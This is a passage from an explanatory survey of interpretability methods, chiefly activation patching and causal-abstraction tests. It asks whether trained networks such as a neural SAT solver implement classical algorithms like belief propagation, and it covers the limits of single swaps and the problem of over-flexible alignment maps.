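*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) intervened on attention in a recurrent Sudoku transformer, using five trained copies and 1,000 puzzles. The results support a role for attention in keeping nearby cells consistent, but the comparison testing whether the choice of cells matters just missed the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.053$). Blocking or spreading attention also shows only that the network needs certain connections, since it doesn't test the value of any quantity passed along them.

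The most complete match with a classical algorithm is for shortest paths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's estimated distance from a starting node:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u\in N(v)}\big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained a GNN to do two such steps on graphs of at most six nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 200. They then corrupted the inputs and used gradients to estimate how much each of the network's 18,240 internal connections affected its answers. This recovered the exact ten-parameter circuit that earlier theory had predicted.

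Ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit, so the interventions were not essential to this result. Training had included a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, which made the circuit easy to see. NeuroSAT was not trained in a way designed to leave only one algorithm's weights.

The method was more useful when He and colleagues trained a network on two tasks at once, shortest paths and breadth-first search, which finds the nodes that can be reached from the start. The network used the distances it had already computed to determine which nodes were reachable, rather than running a separate search. Correct answers would not have revealed this shortcut.

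In other cases, patching has helped researchers propose an algorithm. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used it to trace how small transformers decide whether one vertex of a graph is reachable from another. For each vertex, the proposed algorithm stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and merges these sets at each layer. The distance covered can then grow exponentially with the number of layers, whereas breadth-first search advances by one edge per step.

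*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle and finds a plan in its hidden state that influences its moves and predicts them about 50 steps ahead. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), locates the plan in particular channels and finds weights that extend it forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. This identifies a state and part of its update rule, and a claim about NeuroSAT would need to do the same.

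Copying a state near the output is less informative. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gave a language model long sequences, each generated by a walk on a graph, and copied the final position's state from one prompt into another. By layer 30, the copied state made the model favor the first graph's edges even when the second prompt had never contained them, so the model wasn't just repeating transitions from the second prompt. But a state copied so late may contain little more than the first run's finished prediction, which would carry over no matter which algorithm produced it.

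### Changing two places at once

Swapping one quantity at a time can miss an interaction between two quantities. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyze this problem in general, and the chain gives a simple case. Let $a$ be the hyperbolic tangent of the message from the first variable to the middle one, and $b$ that of the message from the middle variable to the last. In the base run, $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.125$. If the experimenter changes $a$, the network recomputes $b$ as $a/2$. If the experimenter changes $b$, $a$ stays at 0.25. In both cases,

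$$(a - 0.25)\Big(b - \frac{a}{2}\Big) = 0$$

A network could add this product to $b$ when it computes the last variable's belief and still match BP on every swap of one message from this base input. The network and BP would differ if the experimenter set $a$ to −0.25 and held $b$ at 0.125. BP would give 0.5625 for the last variable, because the belief depends only on $b$, while the network would give 0.5. Using several base inputs would also expose this particular term, but changing both messages tests for it directly.

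Kadu and colleagues prove that when one quantity depends linearly on another, as here, single swaps miss 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of cubic hypotheses for two locations and 71.4% for five. In real language models, single swaps never missed the interaction completely. But in 171 of the 185 runs they examined, the mean square of the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large under joint swaps as under single swaps.

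Single swaps can still be adequate in practice. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Nobody knows whether single swaps would also be adequate for a trained SAT solver.

The choice of swaps also limits the conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interventions support claims about average effects over the inputs tested, but that claims about how an untried change would have affected one input are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Classical algorithms help because anyone can compute what BP would return after any swap on any instance.

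### Several algorithms that pass the same test

Even if every swap matches one algorithm, another may match as well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or". They then looked for ways to assign an algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons so that every interchange intervention gave the right output. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect assignments, including at least one for each.

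They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate readings per subnetwork.

The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, probably because fewer neurons were left over.

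These results concern very small networks, Boolean functions and algorithms made from logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations. Only disagreements about the algorithm matter for whether a network implements BP, and their example does contain one.

"Exclusive or" has only four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, apart from the noise added to them. A SAT solver can be tested on an unlimited number of formulas, with quantities swapped in many different rounds, which should rule out more rival readings. But its hidden states also contain many more places to find a match. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does.

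### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A stronger result concerns the map between hidden states and the algorithm's quantities. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if this map can be any reversible function, however complicated, an algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for formulas and text.
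- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- Every possible output can be reached from some hidden state at every layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map recover the input from the hidden state and compute what the algorithm would do. The third lets it produce a new hidden state that leads to the required output. The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and turn the new state into that output.

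Some GNNs violate the second condition. If all vertices start with the same vector, a GNN gives the same vector to every vertex of a six-vertex ring and of two separate triangles, because every vertex has two neighbors. The largest cut has six edges in the ring and four in the two triangles. But this exception helps little, because irregular graphs or random starting vectors usually make the states different.

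The experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that could not solve the task, which was to predict which of two people receives something in a short story. With a flexible learned map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on essentially all swaps. Trained models too small to have learned the task also matched it, though somewhat less well. An interchange test with such a map therefore can't distinguish a trained network that solves the task from an untrained one.

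The test is just as uninformative for BP on the implicit graph discussed earlier. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* derives that graph from the network's own weights, so any swap in the network is automatically a swap in BP.

The usual reply is to restrict the map. When the same researchers allowed only rotations of the hidden state, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed that model's performance during training. They admit they have no formal argument for preferring such maps. For a SAT solver, the restriction suggested earlier was to use one rule for every variable, round and formula. That restriction has an independent justification, because the candidate algorithms treat all variables alike.

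A second reply is to require the map to work on new instances. In the story task, the flexible map failed when the test stories used names absent from the stories it was fitted on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense under a very complicated map, but argues that a good explanation should also predict behavior in new circumstances. One could fit a map for BP's messages on small trees, freeze it, and swap messages on larger trees and on graphs with loops. We would not expect a map that had only memorized the small trees to predict BP's errors there.

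Restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions if one separates the inputs cleanly and the other controls the output. Copying a value along the combined direction then changes the output as predicted, although the network never uses the first direction to set the second. The same can happen with rotations under stricter conditions.

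This occurred in a test of two-digit addition with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers hypothesized that the model stores whether the sum of the ones digits carries over. Using a slightly extended rotation, they found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing that subspace only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly relied on the subspace when adding normally, even though swaps there could change its answer.

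The same check applies to the three-variable chain. If the copied directions contain the only message from the first variable, removing them should leave the last variable with a probability of 0.5. If the network still returns 0.5625, it is getting the evidence by another route or compensating for the loss, so a successful swap along those directions would be poor evidence that it normally runs BP.
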